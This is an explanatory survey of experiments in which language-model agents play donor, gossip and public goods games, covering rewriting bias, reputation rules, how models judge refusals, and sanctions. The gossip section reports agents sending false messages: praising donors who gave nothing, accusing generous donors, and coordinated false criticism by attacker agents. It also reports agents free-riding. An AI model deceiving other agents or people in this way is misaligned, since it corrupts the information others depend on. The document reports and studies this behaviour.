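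Vallinder and Hughes also compared newcomers with survivors. Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. They present this as anecdotal, but a rewriting bias would produce this pattern, so rewriting is more likely than selection to be the source of most of Claude's rise.

The printed strategies fit that account but don't prove it. All three first-generation Claude examples open with a gift of 40%, and the three from the tenth generation open with 55%, 60% and 62%. Two of GPT-4o's first-generation examples open with 20%, while its tenth-generation examples open with 1%, 6% and 6%. An opening gift is useful evidence because it can't be a response to what a partner did, but selection could also have changed it.

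A gap between newcomers and survivors can have causes other than bias. Newcomers see the survivors' scores, so they might lean towards the highest-scoring strategy. This is a kind of selection, but the formula counts it as rewriting. Newcomers might also work out that everyone gets richer when everyone gives more. Strictly, rewriting bias is only the part of the gap that would remain if the scores carried no information.

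### A market with a neutral control

In October 2026, Pilgrim and colleagues published an experiment with the control that the donor game lacked. For 25 rounds, twenty agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered arithmetic questions such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The agents differed only in their system prompt, the instructions a model reads before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong.

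In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. To replace each bankrupt agent, the program picked one of the five most profitable agents and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation".

The neutral condition had no money and no bankruptcy. Each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times. They told neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts about the payment rule or anyone's results, so neither could improve a prompt on purpose. This removes the ambiguity about scores in the donor game.

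Both markets put the first agents under heavy pressure. In the accuracy market, an agent needs to get 80% of its answers right to break even, but the first agents got only 37% right and lost an average of about 215 units a round. In the token market, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens per answer, but the first agents used about 309.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
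|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy rose by 57 points in the accuracy market and by 29 points in the neutral condition, where survival was random. The accuracy market finished 27 points above the neutral condition, so rewriting could account for about half of its rise.

The share of the change attributed to rewriting is probably too high. The accuracy market replaced an average of 0.74 agents per round and the neutral condition replaced two, so Claude rewrote prompts far more often in the neutral runs. If the drift builds up with each rewrite, the neutral runs overstate the effect of rewriting in the accuracy market. The neutral rise was also not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.117), though with ten runs a real drift could easily fail to reach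 significance.

In the token market, the simple before-and-after comparison instead understates the effect of selection. Accuracy fell by 27 points from its starting level but finished 57 points below the neutral condition. Rewriting seems to have raised accuracy, while selection lowered it by more. The comparison with the neutral condition is cleaner here because the token market replaced 1.99 agents per round, almost exactly as many as the neutral condition.

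Accuracy fell in the token market, even though nothing there penalized it, because agents that wrote less also worked through less of the problem. The surviving prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator". Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute the declines in accuracy and token use in the token market to selection, along with the rise in accuracy in the accuracy market. They do not attribute the accuracy market's rise in token use to selection, because it was not significantly larger than in the neutral condition.

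Ancestry gives separate evidence of selection. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral runs. This check is harder to use in the donor game because each newcomer reads six strategies and has no single parent.

The task was arithmetic, and one agent's answer did not affect another's earnings. In the donor game, whether generosity raises an agent's earnings depends on how the other agents treat generous players. The experiment therefore shows that rewriting can look like selection and that a neutral control can distinguish the two. It does not show whether Claude makes donation strategies more generous when it rewrites them.

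### Measuring rewriting bias without selection

Other researchers have measured rewriting bias by leaving selection out altogether. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 rewrites, using six models and three different instructions. They measured properties such as length and toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language, and fitted a line to the starting and final values:

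final value = I + s × starting value

If s is between −1 and 1, repeated chains settle at I/(1 − s), which Perez and colleagues call an attractor. Its strength is 1 − |s|. Suppose strategies that start by giving 20% end up giving 50%, and strategies that start at 60% stay there. Then s is 0.25, I is 45, and the attractor is a gift of 60%, with a strength of 0.75.

Toxicity quickly fell towards zero with all the models, but GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B made them longer. It is therefore plausible that Claude's rewriting raised giving and GPT-4o's lowered it. Looser instructions also pulled texts more strongly towards the attractor than an instruction to rephrase without changing the meaning. The donor game's instruction to modify the survivors' advice is loose.

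*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, a 2024 paper, describes how cognitive scientists used chains of learners to reveal people's prior expectations about categories, causes and proportions. A similar chain of donation strategies could reveal a model's default level of generosity.

More recent models show the same pull. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, wrote ten texts that made the same claims about artificial sweeteners, with confidence ranging from 2.4 to 7.2 on a ten-point scale. They sent each text through 100 separate chains of 100 Gemini 3.0 Flash agents, which had to pass on the important parts. All ten texts ended near 4.4, and the spread between them shrank by 87.5%.

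The direction of this kind of bias depends on the starting point. For example, a model might rewrite a strategy of giving 40% to be more generous and a strategy of giving 90% to be less generous. The bias would then have less effect as a group approached the attractor, the level of giving toward which rewriting pulls, and giving would level off even without selection. To measure the bias in the donor game, researchers would need to start from several levels of giving.

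Rewriting can also weaken selection by producing little variation among agents. Frank writes the selection term as the strength of selection multiplied by the variance of the trait, so if all agents give about the same amount, S and M can hardly differ. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models rewrite small programs 300 times in a row, accepting every valid version. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 50 different wordings of the instruction, the median chain produced about 10 distinct program structures, compared with about 143 for ordinary random mutation. The number depended heavily on the wording. Asking for "a small mutation" gave an average of 1.7 structures, while asking for "exploratory modifications" gave 140.

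Such narrow variation does not always prevent adaptation. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes a lineage of models that improved steadily on the trait under selection, about as fast as a baseline in which an ordinary program made the mutations. Traits not under selection drifted, including the facts and the story the models carried.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* covers the opposite case, in which selection acts without any rewriting bias. Each agent's type consisted of a model and either a collective or a selfish attitude, and agents copied types exactly. Random mutation changed the model and the attitude each with a probability of 0.25% per generation. It favoured neither attitude, so mutation alone would leave about half the population collective. In the public goods game, the collective share ended at 40% in groups of four and 11% in groups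 of 64. Selection can therefore work against cooperation when copying does not favour it, although these agents, unlike donors, could not see individual players' records.

### A test for the donor game

The most direct test would be to repeat the donor game with survivors chosen at random and everything else unchanged. The prompt would still say that the advice comes from the best-performing half, which would be false in these runs, because changing that sentence could change what newcomers write. If giving rose as fast as in normal runs, selection would not be needed to explain the trend. If giving stayed flat, rewriting bias alone could not explain it. Shuffling the scores shown next to the strategies in some runs would also help show how much newcomers learn from them.

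Choosing survivors at random would not remove the effect of partners on how much agents give, since generous newcomers can still draw larger gifts from everyone else. To control for this, Vallinder and Hughes suggest comparing new agents' strategies against a fixed background population. Survivors' and newcomers' strategies would face the same partners with the same histories, so a consistent difference in giving would have to come from the strategies. Researchers could also write the advice that new agents receive, recommending opening gifts of 20%, 50% and 80%, and test whether each model raises or lowers those amounts.

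Five runs per condition would be too few because the original Claude runs varied so widely. At 2024 prices, 20 Claude runs with normal survival and 20 with random survival would cost about $408.

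## Refusing to help as a punishment: reputation and gossip

In a donor game, agents can punish a free-rider by refusing to help it, without paying to fine it. This works only if other agents can tell a justified refusal from a selfish one.

Whether they can depends on the rule they use to judge donors. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) compares four common rules. Under all four, helping a recipient in good standing earns the donor a good reputation and refusing one earns a bad reputation. The rules differ only over recipients in bad standing:

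| Rule | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |

Simple standing and stern judging protect a donor who refuses a free-rider. Image scoring and shunning turn that donor into an outcast as well.

### A donor game with public gossip

In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, the program gave every donor an accurate record of what others had done. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, released in February 2026, describes a donor game in which agents learn about strangers only from what other agents write about them.

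Nine agents run on the same model. Each round, the program picks two of them, one as donor and one as recipient. The donor either pays 1 unit to give the recipient 5 or does nothing. Each agent alternates between the two roles. No two agents meet twice, so an agent can't repay a favour directly. The game ends after 36 rounds, when every possible pair has met once and each agent has been a donor four times.

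Only the recipient sees what the donor did. The recipient then writes a short public message about it in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. All agents can read all earlier messages. The messages don't change anyone's payoff, and recipients can lie. The researchers told the agents to maximize their own reward and did not tell them to cooperate, although they pointed out that the messages are permanent and visible to everyone.

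### When helping pays

The prompt also includes a discount factor γ, which sets how much an agent should value future rewards. At γ = 0.99, a unit in the next round is worth 0.99 units now. Suppose that donors refuse anyone who has a reported refusal on record. A donor who keeps helping pays c, receives b the next time, pays c again and so on, which is worth

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²)

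A donor who refuses gets nothing, now or later. Helping is therefore at least as good as refusing when γ ≥ c/b, which here means γ ≥ 0.2.

This holds only if the game has no known end and players gossip about what donors did. If everyone knows which round is last, the backward reasoning described earlier rules out cooperation. Without gossip, future partners never find out what a donor did. Even with gossip, cooperation isn't guaranteed, because if all donors ignore the messages and refuse, nobody gains by helping.

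The proof for the gossip game has a gap on punishment. It assumes that recipients report every refusal as a defection, even if the recipient is a known free-rider. A donor who punishes a free-rider by refusing would then lose all the future help they could have kept by helping, so by the proof's own calculation the donor should help. Agents who write in ordinary language could close the gap by making an exception for justified refusals, but the only witness to such a refusal is the free-rider, who may not report it as justified.

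### What gossip changed

The researchers tested eight models, with five runs in each condition. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which donors helped, with γ at 0.99. In the open-ended game, the agents believed that play would continue indefinitely.

| Model | Type | Open-ended, no gossip | Open-ended, gossip | Known end, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | Chat | 36 | 99 | 96 |
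| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | Chat | 0 | 94 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Chat | 0 | 94 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8 | 60 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | Reasoning | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Reasoning | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Reasoning | 0 | 69 | 0 |

Gossip made all eight models more helpful in the open-ended game. With gossip, the chat models helped 87% of the time on average and the reasoning models 85%. The two types differed more when the game had a known end and helping was no longer in their interest. All four reasoning models almost completely stopped helping, while two of the chat models, GPT-4o Mini and Llama 4 Maverick, often continued.

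Varying the discount factor gives a sharper test. At γ = 0.1, below the threshold of 0.2, o4-mini helped 1% of the time, compared with 97% at 0.5. DeepSeek-V3.1 with thinking on went from 0% to 80%. GPT-4o Mini helped every time at both values, so its cooperation had little to do with incentives. Kimi-K2 helped 52% of the time at 0.1, even though the researchers classed it as a reasoning model. They also describe Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 as weaker reasoners, so the grouping is loose.

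DeepSeek-V3.1 allows a cleaner comparison because the same model was run with and without thinking. Both versions always refused to help when the game had a known end or there was no gossip. In the open-ended game with gossip, thinking raised the rate of helping only from 94% to 100%. The difference was larger in a second game, where both partners chose at the same time whether to help each other. There, the rate was 68% without thinking and 100% with it.

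Part of the reasoning models' apparent shrewdness may come from the prompt. In the main runs, the researchers told agents to reason backwards from the last round if the game had a known end, and otherwise to check whether a single deviation would benefit them. Without this advice, DeepSeek-V3.1 with thinking on and o4-mini still helped every time in the open-ended game. The researchers did not repeat this test in games with a known end, where the advice leads to refusing to help.

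Newer reasoning models differ in how they behave near the end of a game. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in the last round of a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated with generous partners, while GPT-5.2 always defected. Reputation still affected how often the newer models cooperated. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 61.9% of the time with partners described as cooperative and 41.5% with partners described as competitive.

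Among small open models, reasoning models seem more sensitive to reputation than ordinary instruction-tuned ones. In *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026), models played single rounds with strangers who had reputation scores. Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, while the gap for instruction-tuned models was 37 points. The scores counted every refusal as bad, so the experiment could not show whether either group would excuse a justified refusal.

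### How well the gossip worked

Gossip helps only if agents understand it in the same way. When the researchers replaced the written messages with an unexplained 0 or 1, o4-mini's rate of helping fell from 98% to 20%. It rose to 99% once all agents knew that 1 meant approval and 0 a warning. Qwen3 reached only 36% even with the explanation, compared with 69% with written messages.

Some of the written messages were false. In one example, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got nothing from a donor but praised the donor for cooperating. In another, an agent running on Qwen3 received a gift but told the others that the donor had defected and deserved no help. A generous donor can lose future help this way even if everyone else is willing to cooperate.

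The researchers also added a greedy agent that never helped and never wrote messages. The other agents helped it less and less as reports of its refusals built up, so they did punish it by withholding help. But this punishment was unusually safe for donors, because only recipients write gossip and the greedy agent wrote none. A harder test would let the greedy agent report the donors who refuse it, then measure whether other agents still help those donors.

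In another test, two attackers never helped, praised each other and falsely criticized everyone else. With most models, the other agents still earned more on average than the attackers. When donors could publish their own account of their actions, DeepSeek-V3.1 with thinking on stayed fully honest and cooperative. Qwen3 agents never helped and told the truth about it only 36% of the time.

These results come from small groups of identical agents that each made only four decisions as a donor per run. The game also required recipients to comment every time, and agents may gossip less when commenting is optional. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) reports less gossip on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, than on the human forum PTT. Finally, every agent could read the full list of messages, which would become impractical in a large population.

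Besides withholding a single gift, agents can shut out a free-rider by cutting ties with it. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) describes RepuNet, a system in which agents also decide whom to stay connected to, and reports that the system prevents cooperation from collapsing.

### How models judge a refusal

In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to judge donors who refuse to help a free-rider, which the gossip experiment did not measure. In each prompt, the researchers described two people, told the model that it already thought the recipient good or bad, and said whether the donor had helped. The model then had to call the donor good or bad. Varying the wording, the names and the kind of help gave 43,200 prompts, a quarter of them for each combination of action and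 reputation.

Nearly all the models rated helping a recipient in good standing as good and refusing one as bad. Their ratings varied widely when the recipient was in bad standing. For ten of the models, the table gives the percentage of cases in which the model rated the donor as good. The gap is the difference between the percentages for refusing bad recipients and refusing good ones, so it measures how well a model separates justified refusals from selfish ones.

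| Model | Refused a bad recipient | Refused a good recipient | Gap | Helped a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.5 | 0.4 | 13.1 | 95.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.1 | 14.5 | 47.6 | 99.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31.1 | 3.2 | 27.9 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 68.5 | 19.7 | 48.8 | 99.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69.9 | 2.5 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.4 | 25.0 | 48.4 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 30.0 | 14.2 | 15.8 | 100 |
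| DeepSeek R1 | 68.4 | 2.5 | 65.9 | 83.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 61.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.6 | 2.2 | 80.4 | 26.5 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku judged almost entirely by image scoring, and Llama 3.3 70B was the only model close to stern judging. In most families, larger and later models moved from image scoring towards simple standing. Some of that shift is just leniency, since GPT-4o excused justified refusals far more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo but also excused selfish ones about six times as often. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model built on V3, excused more justified refusals and fewer selfish ones than V3 did. That fits the idea that reasoning helps a model take context into account, but it is only one pair of models.

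The ratings also depended on details that are not part of the judging rules. Models were much less likely to excuse refusing to help a bad recipient when the prompt described a concrete need, such as money to eat, and spelled out the costs and benefits. Changing the names to suggest a different gender or region moved average ratings by up to almost ten percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often declined to judge, particularly when the donor had refused to help, so its figures cover only the cases it rated.

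### One refusal, two judges

Suppose Ann refuses to help Bob, a known free-rider. Everyone in their group helps people in good standing and refuses people in bad standing, and they all get their opinions of others from the same model. The probability that Ann keeps her good standing is 13.5% if that model is Claude 3.5 Haiku and 82.6% if it is Llama 3.3 70B.

Ann's next donor is Carol. If Ann has lost her good reputation, Carol refuses to help her, and the judge then rates Carol for refusing someone with a bad reputation. Although neither woman is selfish, the chance that both end up with bad reputations is 75% (0.865 × 0.865) with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge and 3% with Llama 3.3 70B.

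Ann might see this coming and help Bob after all. Say that helping costs 1 and brings the recipient 5, and that Ann will need help once before anyone judges her again. Her expected earnings are:

| Judge | Ann refuses Bob | Ann helps Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.1 | 0.3 |

With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, Ann does much better by helping Bob, the free-rider, and Bob has little reason to change. Helping Bob is slightly better for Ann even with GPT-4o, which usually excuses her refusal. Refusing is worthwhile only if it lowers Ann's chance of a good rating by less than c/b, or 20 percentage points here. Only four of the 21 models meet that condition: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 7B meets it only because it rates nearly everybody good, which would include free-riders.

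### What the ratings predict for a whole population

Pires and colleagues put the ratings into an evolutionary model of 100 people playing the donor game. Each person always helps, never helps, or helps only those in good standing, and people tend to copy strategies that earn more. Everyone adopts the language model's judgement of each donor. When recipients gain five times what donors give up and everyone shares the same view of reputations, the evolutionary model predicts help in about 96% of encounters under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning.

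Most of the language models fall between image scoring and simple standing, and only Llama 3.3 70B comes close to the maximum. GPT-4o does worse than its judgments about bad recipients would suggest, because it rates about a fifth of selfish refusals as good, so free-riders too often keep a good reputation.

The ranking changes when people keep their opinions of each other private. Cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's ratings then falls almost to zero, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's still support a moderate amount. Stern judging sustains cooperation only when people agree about the recipient. If Ann thinks Bob is bad and refuses to help him, Carol, who thinks Bob is good, sees Ann as selfish. Carol then refuses to help Ann, and the disagreement spreads. Image scoring avoids this because it ignores the recipient's reputation.

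Telling a model to aim for cooperation doesn't reliably help. Pires and colleagues told four models that their ratings could influence other people and that the goal was to maximize cooperation. All four moved towards image scoring. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, went from excusing 69.9% of justified refusals to excusing 44.3%. This shift should help when opinions are private, but when everyone shares the same reputations, image scoring supports less cooperation than simple standing or stern judging.

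A population can fail to cooperate because its members judge badly, even if most of them are willing to help. Remedies for bad judgement, such as better judging rules or a shared record of whom each donor refused, differ from remedies for selfishness. It is uncertain how far bad judgement explains failures in real groups of agents, because Pires and colleagues modelled people who copy one language model's opinions without question, and the language models themselves never played the game or had anything at stake.

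Bad judgement also can't explain every failure. GPT-4o excused most justified refusals in this study, yet its agents failed in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, probably because they weren't generous. Newer models don't necessarily judge better. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still disapproved of justified refusals when they had only a basic prompt.

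## A public goods game in which agents choose whether to allow sanctions

Donors can punish a free-rider by withholding help, but contributors to a shared pool need another way to target one. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents choose each round between joining a sanctioning institution and joining a group without sanctions, the same choice that Gürerk's 2006 experiment gave people.

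The games ran between January and March 2025 with models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta that are now old. The main finding was that reasoning models, which are trained to work through a long chain of thought before answering, cooperated less than ordinary models.

### How a round works

Seven agents running on the same model play 15 rounds. After choosing a group with or without sanctions, each agent gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into that group's pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.6 and splits it equally among the group's members. Members of the sanctioning group then see what the others gave and get 20 more tokens, which they can keep or spend on sanctions. As in Gürerk's experiment, each token spent on a reward gives the recipient 1, and each token spent on punishment takes away 3. Agents in the sanction-free group also get 20 more tokens but can only keep them, so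 agents in both groups receive the same allowance.

In a sanctioning institution with n members, an agent who contributes c tokens earns

payoff = (20 − c) + 1.6 × pool / n + 20 − tokens spent on sanctions + rewards received − 3 × punishments received

If everyone contributes everything and nobody uses sanctions, each agent gets 32 tokens from the pool and keeps the second 20, for a total of 52. If nobody contributes, each agent earns 40. An agent that free-rides while the six others contribute everything earns 67.4, which is 15.4 more than it would earn by contributing too, and the contributors earn 47.4 each.

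A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four. Each contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total, so across all seven agents

average payoff = 40 + 0.6 × average contribution − 4 × average number of punishment tokens spent per agent

Rewards drop out of this formula. However many the agents exchange, the group as a whole is no richer.

Each agent sees its own choices, reasons and results from the last five rounds, along with an anonymous record of what everyone did. The program reshuffles the agents' numbers every round, so agents can't follow one another over time. They also can't send messages. The prompts don't specify a goal, although the group-choice prompt includes an instruction to reason deeply about the best strategy.

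### What the models did

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran each model five times, except for o1-preview and the high-effort setting of o3-mini, which they ran once each to save money. They counted an agent as a free-rider in rounds when it gave 5 tokens or fewer, and as a high contributor when it gave 15 or more.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose sanctions (%) | Free-riders (%) | High contributors (%) | Punishments per reward |
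|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in Gürerk's experiment | 18.3 | 92.9 (end of game) | Near 0 (end of game) | 86.1 (end of game) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6 | 0 | 92.2 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9 | 0 | 83.4 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5 | 0 | 76.6 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5 | 0 | 53.0 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70.5 | 29.5 | 65.7 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100 | 0 | 10.7 | 0.71 |
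| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9 | 7.2 | 0 | 0.22 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 47.6 | 51.4 | 43.8 | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0 | 69.3 | 24.0 | 0.60 |

Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini differed most. Llama's agents almost always chose to allow sanctions, contributed nearly all their tokens and never free-rode. The o1-mini agents mostly chose not to allow sanctions, contributed about a quarter of their tokens and free-rode in more than two thirds of their decisions.

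Llama's agents contributed about as much as people did, but the figure for people comes from the last round, and most of them had avoided sanctions at first. Llama's 99.6% is an average over all 15 rounds, so its agents must have chosen sanctions almost unanimously from the start.

### What punishment cost the groups

High contributions did not always mean high earnings. GPT-4o earned the most per round, even though Llama's agents gave 5 tokens more on average. The payoff formula gives an estimate of what each group lost to punishment:

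| Model | Payoff expected without punishment | Actual payoff | Lost per agent per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.23 | 48.07 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.23 | 46.83 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.60 | 45.71 | 2.9 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 45.57 | 43.71 | 1.9 |
| o1-preview | 45.54 | 43.49 | 2.1 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 46.64 | 41.47 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.93 | 41.40 | 7.5 |
| o1-mini | 43.23 | 39.83 | 3.4 |
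| o3-mini, high effort | 47.54 | 36.95 | 10.6 |

The losses are estimates based on the assumption that tokens disappear only through punishment. For a few models, the cumulative payoffs that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report imply somewhat smaller losses.

The o1-mini and high-effort o3-mini groups earned less per agent than the 40 tokens they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary model, contributed three quarters of its tokens but earned barely more than 40, which was less than two of the reasoning models, low-effort o3-mini and o1-preview.

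Agents can also punish a lot even when the ratio of punishments to rewards is low. Llama's loss of 4.4 tokens corresponds to about 1.1 punishment tokens per agent per round. If its ratio of 0.06 is based on tokens, its agents also spent about 18 tokens each per round on rewards, nearly all they had left.

### Rewards instead of punishment

People used more punishments than rewards, whereas every model did the reverse. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that the models understand deterrence, and suggest that cooperation might be less stable as a result.

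A simpler explanation for the ordinary models is that they had no free-riders to deter. If everyone already contributes, punishing someone wastes four tokens, while rewarding someone costs the group nothing. People did have free-riders to punish in the early rounds, and the human ratio of 1.66 appears to include those rounds.

Rewards can also deter free-riding, as long as they depend on what an agent contributed. In a full group of seven, free-riding brings an extra 15.4 tokens. The other six agents can wipe out that gain by each spending one punishment token, which takes 18 tokens from the free-rider and costs the group 24 in total. They can also wipe it out by each withholding three reward tokens that they would have given to a contributor, which is equivalent to refusing to help in a donor game. This also costs the free-rider 18 tokens but destroys none.

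Llama's agents did not clearly use rewards this way. One agent proposed rewarding all members equally because they had all contributed, but equal rewards cancel out, since each agent gives as much as it receives. In the last round, an agent suggested favouring members who had received fewer rewards so far, which would make rewards depend more on past luck than on contributions. Gürerk also found that cooperation declined when people had only rewards, which is another reason for caution.

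Punishment doesn't seem to have kept Llama's contributions up, either. In one run, a punishment token removed only 1 token instead of 3, and the agents still gave 18.8 tokens on average. In another, each punishment cost 3 tokens, and they gave 18.5. Each setting was run only once, but the results suggest that Llama's agents would have contributed under almost any sanctions. It is unclear how they would treat a real free-rider, because all seven agents ran on the same model. Researchers could test this by adding one scripted agent that never contributes and checking whether the others punish it or stop rewarding it.

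GPT-4o-mini's behavior is a stronger reason to doubt that models understand deterrence. Its agents punished once for every two times they rewarded, but none of them gave 5 tokens or fewer, so they must have punished agents who gave at least a moderate amount. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues do not report whom the agents punished, so it is hard to tell how much of this was antisocial punishment.

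### Four patterns over time

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the models by how their contributions changed over the 15 rounds, and call the four ordinary models increasingly cooperative. One Llama agent whose reasons they print gave 10 tokens in the first round, 18 in the third and all 20 by the sixth.

They describe o1-mini as increasingly defecting, because its contributions fell towards zero as its agents left the sanctioning institution.

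At low and medium effort, o3-mini hardly changed. One medium-effort agent chose sanctions and gave exactly 10 tokens in all 15 rounds. In the first round, when it knew nothing about the others, it called 10 tokens a balance between its own benefit and the group's. In later rounds it explained that the others had also given 10 and that keeping to the norm was safe. If all seven agents do this without using sanctions, none exploits the others or tries giving more, and each earns 46 tokens, 6 fewer than with full contributions.

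The remaining two models, o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini, were unstable. One o1-preview agent started in the sanctioning institution and left in round 4 for what it saw as a guaranteed 40 tokens. It later returned, and in round 9 it received 19 reward tokens and earned 66. In round 14 it argued that giving all 20 tokens was best whatever the others did, since it would earn 52 even as the only member. This is correct for a group of one, where each contributed token returns 1.6. With even one other member, the return drops to 0.8, so keeping the tokens earns more.

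These patterns describe a few models and may not apply to others. Only o1-mini fits the defecting pattern, and the unstable pattern comes from two single runs.

### How one agent became a free-rider

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues quote the reasoning of an o1-mini agent that began as a moderate cooperator. In round 1 it joined the sanctioning institution and contributed 10 tokens. Its stated reason for joining was that sanctions and rewards could encourage others to contribute. It finished the round with about −10.7 tokens, and its explanation cited the punishments it had received. An agent that contributes 10 tokens has at least 32 before sanctions, so sanctions reduced this agent's total by at least 43 tokens, including anything it spent on sanctions itself.

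In round 2 the agent moved to the sanction-free group and gave nothing. It noted that the others had given around 10 tokens and concluded that "the optimal strategy to maximize personal gain in this setting is to free-ride". In round 3 it compared its loss under sanctions with its gain from free-riding and stayed in that group. It gave the same reasons in round 6, and by round 10 it was still free-riding, now because others in the group were also giving little or nothing.

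The agent reported that it had contributed about as much as the others when they punished it. Some of that punishment was therefore probably antisocial, and the agent was unlikely to learn from it that contributing more would protect it. It learned instead to avoid the sanctioning institution. Round 1 dropped out of the agent's five-round history after round 6, but the agent could still read about that round because its history included the reasons it had given earlier, which mentioned the punishment.

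Heavy punishment alone does not explain why o1-mini's cooperation collapsed, because GPT-4o-mini's agents seem to have faced similar punishment and reacted very differently. If the estimated losses fell only on members of the sanctioning institution, each member lost about 12 tokens per round with o1-mini and about 13 with GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's agents also left the sanctioning institution often, but they kept contributing outside it.

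### What the stated reasons show

The agents had to explain every decision in writing. GPT-4o then labeled each explanation with one or more of 15 types of reason, such as fostering cooperation or avoiding risk. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues checked some of the labels by hand.

The table shows how often some of the reasons appeared when agents decided how much to contribute.

| Reason | Increasingly cooperative models (%) | o1-mini (%) |
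|---|---|---|
| Fostering cooperation | 91.5 | 28.1 |
| Game-theoretic self-interest | 3.6 | 35.9 |
| Free-riding on others | 0.1 | 28.3 |
| Any economic reason | 86.4 | 92.0 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that successful groups reasoned pro-socially while failing groups calculated their own advantage. The last row complicates this, because both kinds of group gave economic reasons most of the time. When choosing a group, the cooperative models and o1-mini gave such reasons equally often (94.5%). Llama's agents often wrote that contributing would increase their own payoff through the pool or later rewards. The models differed more in what they thought would raise their own earnings than in whether they mentioned them.

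The reasons an agent gives may justify its choice without having caused it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) acknowledges this about the 8,807 private thoughts it analyses from agents in a different collaboration task, but argues that the thoughts still capture part of the decision because the same patterns recur across runs.

The agents' stated reasons did not always match their contributions. In the last round, the o1-preview agent argued for giving 20 tokens but gave 10. The main prompts had agents write their reasons before choosing, so the text could influence the decision. When an alternative prompt asked for the group and contribution first and the reasons afterwards, Llama's agents still gave 18.8 tokens. Their generosity did not depend on writing a cooperative argument just before each contribution, although they could still read their reasons from earlier rounds.

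Some of the gap between the models is also close to circular, because an agent that gives nothing and accurately describes what it is doing will get the free-riding label. The comparison therefore partly shows that agents described their behaviour correctly, which is weak evidence of why they chose it. The classifier, GPT-4o, was also one of the cooperative models in the experiment, so an independent one would have been better.

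### Does reasoning make models free-ride?

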